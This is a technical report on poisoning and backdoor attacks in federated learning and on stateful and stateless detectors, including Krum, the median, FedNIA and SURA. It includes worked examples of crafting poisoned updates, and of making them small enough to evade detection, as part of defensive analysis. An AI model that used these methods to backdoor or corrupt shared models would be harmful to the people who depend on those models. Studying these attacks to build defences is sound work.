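# Stateful and stateless detection of poisoning in federated learning: what it costs to track each client's updates

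## How federated learning is poisoned, and what a detector can remember

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data from many holders without collecting the data in one place. The data holders, called clients, may be devices such as phones and sensors, or organisations such as hospitals and banks. A server sends the clients the current shared model (the global model). Each client trains it further on its own data and sends back only the result. Google uses the method for its Gboard phone keyboard. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists other applications in finance, drug discovery and medical records, some of which were only proposals at the time.

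The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on, and a client can poison the global model by sending back a result that corrupts it. A detector is a program, usually on the server, that tries to identify the clients responsible. A stateless detector examines the results of one round of training and then discards them. A stateful detector keeps a record of each client's behaviour over time, which can expose attackers that cannot be identified from a single round. However, the record takes up storage, contains information about the clients, and may be of little use once training restarts from scratch.

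### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning together with the procedure that later work usually takes as its baseline, federated averaging. At the start of round t the server picks some clients at random and sends them the global model w_t. Each client makes a few training passes over its local data and returns its own version of the model. The server then takes a weighted average:

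$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here S_t is the set of clients in the round, n_k is the number of training examples on client k, and n is the total number of examples across those clients. A client's update is whatever it returns. The client can instead return the difference between its local model and w_t, and the new global model is the same.

In this example, three clients train a model with a single parameter, currently at 1.00. Client B has 300 examples and the other two have 100 each. The table shows the honest round and two in which client C cheats.

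| Client | Weight | All honest | C sends an extreme update | C sends a discreet update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.30 | −2.00 | 0.95 |
| New global model | | 1.16 | 0.50 | 1.09 |

In the extreme case, C wanted the global model to equal exactly 0.50. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one client can move a weighted average to any target. C calculates the update to send by subtracting the others' weighted updates from the target and dividing by its own weight: (0.50 − (0.24 + 0.66))/0.2 = −2.00. A real model has millions of parameters, and the same calculation works for each of them.

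The proof assumes that C knows what A and B will send, but in practice C often doesn't need to know. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual shortcut. Late in training, the honest clients' differences nearly cancel out, so an attacker only has to scale up the change it wants.

An update of −2.00 is easy to spot next to 1.10 and 1.20, but C's discreet update of 0.95 is not. It lies 0.175 below the weighted average of A and B, which is 1.125, and C's honest update of 1.30 lies 0.175 above it. A test of distance from the other clients therefore cannot distinguish the two. Yet with the discreet update, the global model makes little more than half the progress it would with the honest one, and C can repeat the attack in the next round.

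### Poisoned data, manipulated updates and backdoors

C can produce a harmful update in two ways. It can tamper with its training data, say by swapping labels, and then run the prescribed training faithfully, or it can ignore the training and craft the update directly. Avent and colleagues treat the first as a special case of the second, because poisoned data always results in an altered update. They leave open how closely data poisoning alone can match the effects of a crafted update. Data poisoning may be the weaker attack, but more clients may be able to carry it out.

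Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* that a client with poisoned data still follows the algorithm, so a detector that looks for departures from the algorithm will miss it. Many attacks both poison the data and alter the update. In one attack they test, a malicious client copies its training images, stamps a small pattern on the copies, relabels them, trains on both the originals and the copies, and then multiplies its update by a chosen factor. They set the factor to 1, which leaves the update unchanged, because the attack still worked and was harder to detect.

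Attackers also differ in what they want. Some want the model to do worse on everything. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen wrong answer only when an input carries a chosen trigger. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small mark to pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird and gives other pictures their usual labels. Not every attack fits one of these types. An attack that ruins the model for everyone except a few clients falls in between, and some targeted attacks need no added trigger. Jia and colleagues tried one that taught a model to classify unripe bananas as cucumbers.

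Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, call backdoors much weaker than general damage because they affect only some inputs. That is a fair measure of how many answers go wrong, but not of how easily anyone would notice. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 20 clients over 100 rounds. Four of the clients were malicious and, in most of the attacks, poisoned half of their images. Under plain averaging, six kinds of backdoor succeeded on 99.32% of triggered images on average. Accuracy on clean images was 53.27%, compared with 52.71% when the server excluded the four attackers, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have preferred the poisoned model.

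### Why honest clients look suspicious

If examples were assigned to clients at random, every client's data would be a fair sample of the whole, and honest updates would differ only by chance. Such data is called independent and identically distributed, or IID. Federated data is rarely IID, because people photograph different things and type different words. McMahan and colleagues define the non-IID case as one where a client's own training objective may be an arbitrarily bad approximation to the common one. In the three-client example, C may be honest and be at 1.30 only because its data is unusual.

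Honest clients are hardest to tell from attackers when their data happens to favour the attacker's target. If a backdoor makes the model answer "cat", for example, honest clients with many cat pictures also push the model towards "cat". Jia and colleagues start from a misclassified input and score each client by how much its updates contributed to the mistake, so these honest clients score much like the attackers. A version of their method that used only this score wrongly flagged more than 10% of the honest clients on CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100. They then added a second score, computed on a random input labelled "cat". Honest clients with many cat pictures score high on both, while attackers score high mainly on the first. With both scores, the method wrongly flagged about 3% of honest clients or less.

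Detectors reject honest clients even when nobody attacks. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided 100 honest clients into ten groups, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and gave each image a 50% chance of going to the group for its class. They ran nine detectors, including two of their own. The best accepted every client, while the worst accepted 57% and so discarded the updates of 43 honest clients in an average round. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) warn in *FLARE* that statistical filters tend to penalise clients with rare data, who may have the most to contribute.

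### Detection and robust aggregation

A server can respond to poisoning by detection or by robust aggregation. In detection, the server identifies clients it judges malicious and drops their updates. In robust aggregation, it replaces the average with a rule that a few bad updates cannot shift far, without having to identify the malicious clients. The simplest such rule is the median, which the server takes separately for each parameter. In the example, the median is 1.20 when all three clients are honest. It falls to 1.10 if C sends −2.00, and stays there even if C sends −1,000,000. A detector that correctly removed C would leave the average of A and B, 1.125.

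So the median limits the harm but doesn't undo it, and it gives B no extra weight for having three times as much data as A. Dou and colleagues object that attackers stay in the system under such rules and keep some influence. Avent and colleagues note that the mathematical guarantees are also unreliable, because they depend on assumptions that non-IID data tends to break. However, a robust rule cannot expel an honest client by mistake.

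Some methods fall between filtering updates and detecting malicious clients. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours and discards the rest, but it does not classify the clients that sent them. Detectors do not always remove the clients they flag. Dou and colleagues ignore a flagged client for that round only, because attackers may be active in some rounds and not in others, and permanent removal would exclude honest clients.

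### Measuring a detector's errors

The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that a detector flags as malicious. The false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it classifies as honest. Some papers instead report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's target inputs that the finished model gives the attacker's label. It suits backdoors, but test accuracy is the natural measure of general damage to the model.

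These rates mean little without the unit behind them. The detector of Kim and colleagues had a recall of 95.2% and a false positive rate of 1.65%, counted over rounds. With 16 honest and four malicious clients over 100 rounds, that makes about 26 honest updates rejected and 19 malicious ones let through. The backdoor still failed, with a success rate of 0.53%, close to the 0.29% of a model trained without the attackers. (The floor is not zero because a clean model sometimes picks the target label by accident.)

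A false positive rate that is harmless for a stateless detector can be ruinous if the server permanently expels each client the first time it is flagged. If errors fell at random, a rate of 1.65% per round would remove about 81% of the honest clients within 100 rounds. Real errors probably cluster on clients with unusual data, in which case the server would expel fewer honest clients, but they would mostly be the ones with unusual data.

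Published rates are also worth checking against each other. In one test by Dou and colleagues, with 30 attackers among 100 clients, a detector is listed with a false positive rate of 1.00, a false negative rate of 0.00 and an overall accuracy of 0.70. Those error rates mean that it flagged all 70 honest clients and caught all 30 attackers, which would make its accuracy 0.30. The figures would fit if the two error columns were swapped, and other rows in the same results have the same mismatch.

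### Levels of memory

Federated averaging does not require the server to keep any record of its clients. McMahan and colleagues saw no reason to store updates once the server had applied them, and noted that the server need not know who sent each one, so clients could use an anonymising network such as Tor. Keeping a record of each client to detect poisoning removes some of this privacy.

In the detector of Kim and colleagues, the server tests each update using ten clean images and a threshold fixed in advance, and keeps no evidence about any client from one round to the next. The detector of Dou and colleagues keeps a global history, meaning past global models or pooled statistics that aren't linked to any client. Its server stores the first 25 or 30 global models, derives 100 artificial training examples from them, and from then on judges each client's model by its error on those examples.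 Because this history contains no record of individual clients, even fifty past attacks by a client don't affect how the server judges its next model.

The simplest record a server can keep on each client is a single score. Younesi and colleagues give each client a reputation that rises with consistent good behaviour and falls with suspicious updates, and the server uses it to weight the client's next contribution. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) tracks the loss each client reports, which is its model's error during training, and keeps a flagged client's weight low for several rounds. Its evidence is narrow because the attacker in the experiment falsified the reported loss, the same number the method tracks. The method in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) keeps a somewhat richer record without storing whole updates. It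 reduces each update to 28 features and requires a stable pseudonym for every client.

A full vector per client has one number for each model parameter, which means 1,663,370 numbers even for a small image network of McMahan and colleagues. Either the server or the client can store it. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) stores it on the client as momentum, a running average of the client's recent gradients (the directions in which its training pushes the model). The client sends this average in place of its latest gradient, and the server uses a robust rule to combine the averages it receives. A malicious client can invent its momentum, but averaging smooths out chance variation in what honest clients send, which leaves an attacker less noise to hide in.

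At the extreme, the server keeps every update from every client. Jia and colleagues come close by saving all updates from every tenth round, so that they can trace the malicious clients after a poisoned model is deployed. Methods that repair a model after an attack may rely on similar archives. Khan and colleagues describe one that uses stored local and global models.

| What is kept | Linked to a client? | Where | Example |
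|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | Nowhere | Kim and colleagues |
| Global history | No | Server | Dou and colleagues |
| One score per client | Yes | Server | Younesi and colleagues |
| One vector per client | Yes | Server or client | *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (client) |
| Every update from every client | Yes | Server | Jia and colleagues (every tenth round) |

"Stateful detector", when unqualified, means a detector that keeps a record linked to particular clients. A detector that keeps only global history is not stateful in this sense.

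### Two meanings of "stateless"

In papers on federated optimisation, which is concerned with training the global model quickly, "stateful" and "stateless" describe the client. A stateless client keeps nothing on the device from one round to the next. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) recommends stateless clients for training across large numbers of phones, partly for privacy and partly because a phone may take part only once, or return after anything it saved has gone stale. *FedFOR* (2022) likewise defines state as local statistics, such as a gradient, that affect the next round of training on the same device, and *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (2025) still uses "stateful clients" in this sense.

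In work on poisoning, "stateless" describes the detector rather than the client. Younesi and colleagues call detectors that work round by round "largely stateless", and this report uses the word in that sense from here on. Whether the detector keeps state is independent of whether the clients do. A server can keep a score for a phone that stores nothing, provided that it recognises the phone when it returns. A bank may save its training state for months while the detector discards its records of the bank after every round. Recognising the client is the harder condition to meet, because in the typical phone setting that Avent and colleagues describe, the server has no client identifiers to attach a score to.

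## Checking whether clients return often enough to be tracked

Even when a server can recognise a client, a record of the client's past behaviour is useful only if the client returns. An operator can use the number of clients, the number sampled in each round and the number of rounds to estimate how often a client will return.

Research on federated optimisation distinguishes two settings. In one, cross-device training, the clients are phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds in all. They say each device will probably take part only once. Singhal, Sidahmed and colleagues add in *Federated Reconstruction* (2021) that in a population of hundreds of millions, more than 99% of clients may never take part.

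In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations such as hospitals and banks. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) describes settings with two to a hundred clients, each expected to join the entire training process. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* advises against storing state on phones but describes it as appropriate for these clients because they take part throughout. The same reasoning applies to a detector's records of each client, wherever the server keeps them.

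### Calculating how often a client reappears

Suppose that the server picks m of M clients at random in each of T rounds, regardless of who took part before. Then, for each client:

$$\text{expected appearances} = \frac{Tm}{M}, \qquad \text{average gap} = \frac{M}{m}\ \text{rounds}$$

With a million clients, 200 per round and 1,000 rounds, each client takes part 0.2 times on average. About 82% of clients never appear, 16% appear once, and under 2% appear twice or more. The server receives 200,000 updates from about 181,000 different clients, so roughly 9% of updates come from clients that have sent one before, and a stateful detector has no record to use for the rest.

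With 100 clients and ten sampled per round, each client returns every ten rounds on average. A detector that compares updates from consecutive rounds can therefore do so for only 10% of the clients in a round, on average. If the detector needs at least two earlier updates from a client, a window of ten rounds contains them for 26% of the clients sampled. A window of 50 rounds raises this to 97%, but some of those updates will be almost 50 rounds old.

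Some cross-silo training uses only a sample of clients in each round. *Explainable Federated Learning for U.S. State-Level Financial Distress Modeling* (2025) sampled only 12 of its 51 clients per round to save bandwidth. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a real medical deployment with two clients. With only two clients, comparing their updates can't show which one is at fault, so each client's own past updates may be the best evidence available.

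### Participation in Google's keyboard

Google's figures for Gboard imply that a phone could take part many times in training the same language model if the model's population of phones is small. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, estimated that the populations for different models ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million phones. They aimed for 6,500 phones per round, and such models typically train for several thousand rounds.

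*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports which phones took part in training a Japanese model. Over 38 days and 3,000 rounds, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Purely random sampling would have reached about 15 million. The server was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times, so contributors sent about 2.3 updates each on average, and about 56% of updates came from a phone that had already contributed. An attacker could presumably take part more often by keeping its phones plugged in and on Wi-Fi, but it would also leave a longer record if the server kept one.

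The table applies the formula to these cases. The 3,000 rounds for the smallest Gboard population are an assumption.

| Training | Clients | Per round | Rounds | Expected appearances | Average gap (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large example | 1,000,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| Gboard, Japanese (Daly and colleagues) | 35.5 million | 6,500 | 3,000 | 0.55 | 5,460 |
| Gboard, smallest population (Xu and colleagues) | 0.8 million | 6,500 | 3,000 | 24 | 123 |
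| Small example | 100 | 10 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| U.S. financial distress model | 51 | 12 | 200 | 47 | 4 |

Phones that do return usually do so after long gaps, partly by Google's design. Google trains its models with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one participant. This guarantee is stronger when each phone takes part rarely and at wide intervals, so a timer on the phone prevents it from returning too soon. Xu and colleagues report that a 24-hour timer produced a minimum gap of 313 rounds for a Spanish model. For an English model with a six-day timer, Daly and colleagues calculate that a phone could take part at most eight times in 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart. A detector with a window of 500 rounds would have found no earlier update from any phone training the English model.

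Google's newer system makes tracking even harder. Each phone uploads its encrypted training data once, and a program in protected hardware on the server does all the training. For the English model, the program could use each upload up to three times. But repeated updates computed from the same upload add no information about how the phone behaves, so for tracking, each phone appears only once.

### Cold start

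A cold start occurs when a detector has no usable record of a client. Every client begins in this state and may return to it after a rebuild. In the example with 100 clients and ten per round, it takes 22 rounds for the expected share of clients seen at least once to reach 90%.

Some stateful optimisation algorithms reduce to stateless ones when clients do not return. The algorithm in *SCAFFOLD* (2019) stores a correction vector for each client, to stop unusual local data from pulling the client's training off course. If the vectors always stay at zero, the algorithm is the same as federated averaging. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) points out that the algorithm also reduces to federated averaging when each client takes part at most once, given a suitable starting value for new clients. *FedFOR* finds that two other stateful methods likewise reduce to a simpler stateless one.

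A stateful detector that never sees a client twice can only apply its rule for new clients. If that rule is to accept them, every attacker can submit one unchecked update, which is enough to ruin a plain average. If the server instead records each newcomer's first update but leaves it out of the average, about 91% of all updates go unused in the million-client example. Applying a stateless test to newcomers is more practical, but the detector is then no better than that test at catching malicious ones. FLANDERS, a detector that predicts each client's next update, has a separate rule for new clients.

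Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) note in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* that honest newcomers start with no reputation score, while a patient attacker can build up a good one before attacking.

### Records that go stale

A client's record becomes less useful while the client is away, because the global model keeps changing and the client's data may change too. In the three-client example, client C honestly sent 1.30 when the global model was at 1.00. Suppose C returns 40 rounds later, when the global model is at 1.50, and honestly sends 1.52. The value C sends has risen from 1.30 to 1.52, and the change it proposes has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.02. A detector that flags clients when either number changes this much would wrongly flag C.

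Experiments with SCAFFOLD give some idea of how quickly clients' records become outdated. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 10 of 100 clients participating in each round. Accuracy was poor in every setting, which the paper attributes to clients updating their correction vectors too rarely.

*Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) tested SCAFFOLD with clients that also returned about every tenth round. Training collapsed in all five runs on CIFAR-10 and in four of five on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. On a set of Shakespeare's text, every run finished and SCAFFOLD was the most accurate method tested. SCAFFOLD didn't get the tuning that most of its competitors received, so poor settings may explain the collapses.

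These results apply only partly to detectors. SCAFFOLD uses its records directly in training, where errors can build up. A detector only compares new updates with its records, so a stale record would lead to false alarms and missed attacks instead. A single reputation score probably goes out of date more slowly than a full vector, which depends on the state of the global model when it was recorded.

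Staleness affects some clients more than others. *Federated Learning under Periodic Client Participation and Heterogeneous Data* (2024) warns that clients that take part less often may have consistently less accurate correction vectors. To prevent this, it updates the vectors using information gathered over a fixed window of rounds, chosen so that all clients are equally represented on average. In a detector, the clients with the oldest records would probably trigger the most false alarms. The server could date each record and give older ones less weight, though this moves rarely seen clients back towards a cold start.

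### Fake and re-registered clients

The calculations so far assume that each client keeps one identity throughout training. But an attacker who can re-register can return under a new identity after the detector flags the old one, and the server will treat the attacker as a new client with no record.

An attacker can also run many fake clients at once, called a Sybil attack. *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes this as a common way to disrupt training. With enough identities, the attacker can use each one so rarely that none builds up much of a record. The fake clients also slow the growth of honest clients' records, because each honest client is sampled less often. If an attacker adds 100 fake clients to a federation of 100 that samples ten per round, the fakes take half the places on average, and the average gap between a client's appearances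 grows from 10 rounds to 20.

Stateful detection can fail even with complete records of every client's updates. Tertulino and colleagues divided hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, all of which took part in every round, and added between two and 15 fake ones. The defences they tested included FoolsGold, a stateful method that adds up each client's past updates and gives little weight to clients whose totals point in nearly the same direction. It stopped fake clients that sent similar updates, but failed when the attacker added different random noise to each fake client's update.

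Robust rules such as the median worked while fake clients were a minority, but every defence that used only the updates failed when half of the participants were fake clients that had trained on real records with flipped labels.

### Registration

A server can make new identities harder to obtain by requiring clients to register. In cross-silo training, much of what registration needs may already exist. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such projects, who suggested using a central coordinator and legal contracts to establish trust between organisations. These arrangements mostly take time and negotiation. One interviewee from a company that provides federated learning platforms said the main bottlenecks were often organisational or contractual, not technical.

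Tertulino and colleagues also tested a formal version of registration. An authority checks each hospital's licence and issues a digital credential, and the server ignores updates from anyone without one. This blocked every fake client, even when fakes made up 60% of the participants. It did not stop registered hospitals that flipped their labels, but adding median aggregation protected the model from both attacks.

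Checking the credentials on a blockchain added about 1% to training time on a local machine. Fees on a large public blockchain would have made training impractical, but a cheaper secondary network was affordable. An ordinary server that checked certificates would avoid the fees. With either method, security depends on the authority that issues the credentials, because an attacker who deceives or corrupts it can still obtain one.

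### Device attestation

Registering phone users would conflict with the anonymity that cross-device systems try to offer. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google instead used device attestation, where Android helps to confirm that the phone and the app are genuine. Attestation makes it harder to join with an emulator or a modified app, but it can't stop someone from using many genuine phones to steer the model. It also doesn't show whether the server has seen a phone before.

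An Android feature called device recall partly fills this gap. According to Android Developers' *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)*, an app can attach three yes-or-no values to a device and read them again after a factory reset. Google keeps the values for three years after the last access. A server could use one value to mark a phone it had flagged for poisoning, and Android Developers Blog (2025) presents the feature as a way to recognise previously flagged devices. But the three values have only eight combinations, which is far too few to store an update, and Google forbids using them to track individual users or devices. Phones also change owners, so Google recommends ignoring or resetting old values.

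Attestation also has drawbacks. Android Developers' *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives a default limit of 10,000 requests a day, although developers who publish on Google Play can ask for more. The English Gboard model was trained in about 100 rounds a day with 6,500 phones each, so attesting every phone in every round would take some 660,000 requests a day. Strict checks also exclude honest users. In May 2025, Google began to require a security update from the past year for its strongest verdict on newer versions of Android, and estimated that this would reduce the number of those verdicts by about 14.5%.

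Attestation can also cover the training itself, which reduces the need to keep a record of each client. In the system Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), protected hardware on the client records how the training program runs and signs a report for the server to check. On a Raspberry Pi, this made training 9–20% slower and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server checked each report in a few milliseconds. No backdoor succeeded in their tests, but the attacks all tampered with the program or its variables while it was running. A client that mislabelled its data before training would probably pass the check.

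## Judging each round alone, and what a single round cannot show

A stateless detector can compare a round's updates with one another, or run each client's model and examine how it behaves. These tests stop many attacks, but they can miss a small, steady bias that fits within the normal variation between honest clients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that, in the worst case, such a bias prevents a server that ignores clients' identities from ever reaching the best model.

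### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose that m clients take part in a round, at most f of them are malicious, and client i sends the update u_i. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each parameter j separately. The coordinate-wise median is the middle one of the m values. For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the values, drops the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest:

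$$\text{trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{m-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{m-f} u_{(i),j}$$

Here u_{(i),j} is the i-th smallest value of parameter j.

Krum compares whole updates instead. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the m − f − 2 nearest other updates, a set written N_i below, and keeps the update with the lowest total:

$$s(i) = \sum_{l \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_l \rVert^2$$

In this example, seven clients with equal amounts of data train a model with one parameter, and the server is set up to tolerate two attackers. Five honest clients send updates of 1.00, 1.10, 1.25, 1.30 and 1.35, which average 1.20. The table shows the result for three choices of updates from the other two clients.

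| Rule | Honest: 1.15 and 1.25 | Both send −2.00 | Both send 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.20 | 0.29 | 1.16 |
| Median | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.22 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Krum | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

When both attackers send −2.00, the median is 1.10, the fourth of the seven sorted values. The trimmed mean drops both attackers' updates along with 1.30 and 1.35, and averages 1.00, 1.10 and 1.25. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its three nearest neighbours and selects the update with the lowest total. That is 1.25, with a total of 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.0225 = 0.035. Each update of −2.00 is at distance zero from the other, but its next two neighbours are 3.00 and 3.10 away, so its total is 18.61.

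When both attackers send 1.05, Krum picks one of their updates. The two updates are identical and lie close to 1.00 and 1.10, so each has a total squared distance of only 0.005 to its nearest neighbours. All three rules now end up further from 1.20 than the plain average does.

Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because attackers could otherwise exploit the distant ones. Suppose the server instead chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker could send −20 and the other −2.33, which would then be the average of all seven updates. The average minimises the total squared distance, so the server would choose −2.33.

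Blanchard and colleagues proved that, with f attackers among m clients, the update Krum chooses points roughly in the right direction if 2f + 2 < m and the noise in honest updates is small compared with the true gradient. With seven clients and two attackers, the gradient must be more than about 7.3 times as long as the typical error in an honest update. The gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches the best model, so this condition eventually fails if the noise stays the same.

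Many engineers prefer MultiKrum, which averages several updates with the lowest totals. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, and better bounds for Krum.

The limit on attackers applies to the clients in each round, not to the federation as a whole. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) criticises some earlier analyses for assuming that every round has more participants than the federation has attackers. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, at least four of the ten are malicious in about 11% of rounds, which breaks Krum's condition. In about 2.5% of rounds, at least half are malicious, and even the median does not protect the model.

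### Failures without an attacker

The first column of the table shows that robust rules can also be less accurate than a plain average when every client is honest. The errors there are small, but Karimireddy and colleagues give examples where they are large and never go away. If each honest value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is 0. But with any odd number of clients, however large, the median is +1 or −1, and so is Krum's choice.

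The same thing happened when Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with half the images from one class, a quarter from the next, and so on. Each of the 16 honest clients computed its update from a single image. Most updates in a round therefore came from the two most common classes, and the median and Krum treated the rest as outliers. Accuracy stalled at about 75%, the share of the data in those two classes. The trimmed mean was not limited to this accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may still be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is closer to a symmetrical bell curve.

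### FedNIA: testing models with random noise

Instead of comparing parameters, a server can compare how the clients' models behave. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif (2025), in *FedNIA*, do this without any test data, by feeding the models random noise. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It generates 100 random inputs and runs them through the current global model and every client's model.
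2. It records the output of every neuron in every layer (the activations) and averages them over the 100 inputs.
3. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the global model's averages.
4. It passes each client's averages through the autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error.
5. It drops any client whose error is more than two standard deviations above the mean for that round, and averages the remaining models.

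The autoencoder learns the global model's normal activations, so it should reconstruct a poisoned model's activations less accurately. This depends on most clients being honest, because otherwise the global model would be a poor reference.

Hallaji and colleagues tested FedNIA over 500 rounds on three non-IID image datasets, with 50 clients, of whom 2% to 20% were malicious. The attackers corrupted images, flipped labels or planted backdoors. FedNIA ranked first against every type of attack, but its lead over one rival on backdoors and over another on flipped labels was not statistically significant. The attackers did not know how the defence worked, and the researchers left better-informed attackers to future research.

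FedNIA's threshold also limits how many attackers it can catch. Hallaji and colleagues justify the threshold with Cantelli's inequality, which implies that at most a fifth of any set of numbers can lie two standard deviations or more above the mean. The share of clients strictly above the threshold must be less than a fifth, so with 50 clients FedNIA can drop at most nine in a round. If ten are malicious, at least one always gets through. That may not have mattered much in these tests, because a single client's backdoor had hardly any effect even on plain averaging.

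FedNIA is not strictly stateless, because the server trains the same autoencoder across rounds, and the autoencoder carries information about earlier global models. This also makes FedNIA slow to start. With no attackers, its accuracy was at first lower than that of plain averaging. But the autoencoder is a form of global history, since it contains no record of any client.

### SURA: testing how fast models unlearn

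SURA, Kim and colleagues' detector, uses its ten clean, labelled images for a form of machine unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. For each client, the server builds a test model from 90% of the client's update and 10% of the round's average update. It then trains the test model for 12 steps to increase its error on the ten images, and measures how much the error rises. SURA rejects clients whose test models show an unusually large rise.

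The networks in these tests use batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the signals inside the network. The 12 steps of extra training distort those averages, so SURA resets them to the global model's values before the server measures the error. In a comparison with matched false positive rates, the reset cut the average backdoor success rate from 29.00% to 0.83%.

The server then converts each client's rise in error, v_i, into a score:

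$$z_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{v_i - \text{median}(v)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}\right)$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. SURA rejects any client with a score above 2.03, a threshold that Kim and colleagues set beforehand using runs without attackers.

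This score is harder for attackers to distort than FedNIA's threshold. Suppose five clients' errors rise by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0. The median is 1.1 and the MAD is 0.1, so the fifth client scores 12.8 and SURA rejects it. For the same numbers, FedNIA's rule would set a threshold of 3.01 and the fifth client would pass. It would pass even with a value of 300, because its own value raises both the mean and the standard deviation used to set the threshold.

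With SURA, backdoors succeeded on 0.53% of triggered images, compared with 81.64% for MultiKrum in the main experiment. SURA's rate stayed below 1% when the server used three other random sets of ten images, so the result did not depend on a lucky choice. But on CIFAR-10, with a different network and the same settings, the rate was 26.13%. It also rose to 94.91% when attackers obtained the server's ten images and adjusted both the direction and the size of their updates to match. SURA uses the same images in every round, so one leak would compromise all later rounds.

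Neither the images nor the threshold depends on what clients have sent, so SURA is genuinely stateless.

### Two situations the server cannot tell apart

FedNIA and SURA both look for clients that stand out, so an attacker can evade them by sending updates that don't, such as client C's 0.95 in the three-client example. Honest updates vary even when all clients draw on the same data, because each client typically computes its update from a small random batch of examples. If attackers push in the same direction every round, by less than this variation, the damage can add up without any update looking unusual. In an experiment with five attackers among 25 clients, Karimireddy and colleagues found that such an attack significantly reduced the accuracy of every robust rule they tested.

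Their Theorem II concerns permutation-invariant algorithms. Imagine a table of everything the server receives, with one row per round and one column per client. An algorithm is permutation-invariant if shuffling the entries within each row, in a different way for each row, never changes its output. If R_s is the list of updates in round s and π_s is any way of reordering it, then:

$$\text{ALG}(R_1, \dots, R_t) = \text{ALG}(\pi_1(R_1), \dots, \pi_t(R_t))$$

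The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all have this property. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that every memoryless algorithm has it, because a client's label carries no information unless the server tracks it from one round to the next. This is strictly true only if the server also treats all clients alike. A server that always gives one trusted hospital extra weight uses that client's identity without remembering earlier rounds.

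The theorem assumes that all honest clients draw on the same data distribution, so each one sends the true gradient plus independent noise with variance of at most σ². A share δ of the clients is malicious. The same clients are malicious throughout, and they know everything the honest clients compute. For any permutation-invariant algorithm, there is then a training problem on which the expected error after t rounds has a floor:

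$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_t)] - f(x^*) \ \geq\ \Omega\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

Here f is the loss, x_t is the model after t rounds, x* is the best model, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around x*. The symbol Ω means "at least of this order", up to a constant factor. The floor doesn't shrink as t grows, so longer training doesn't help.

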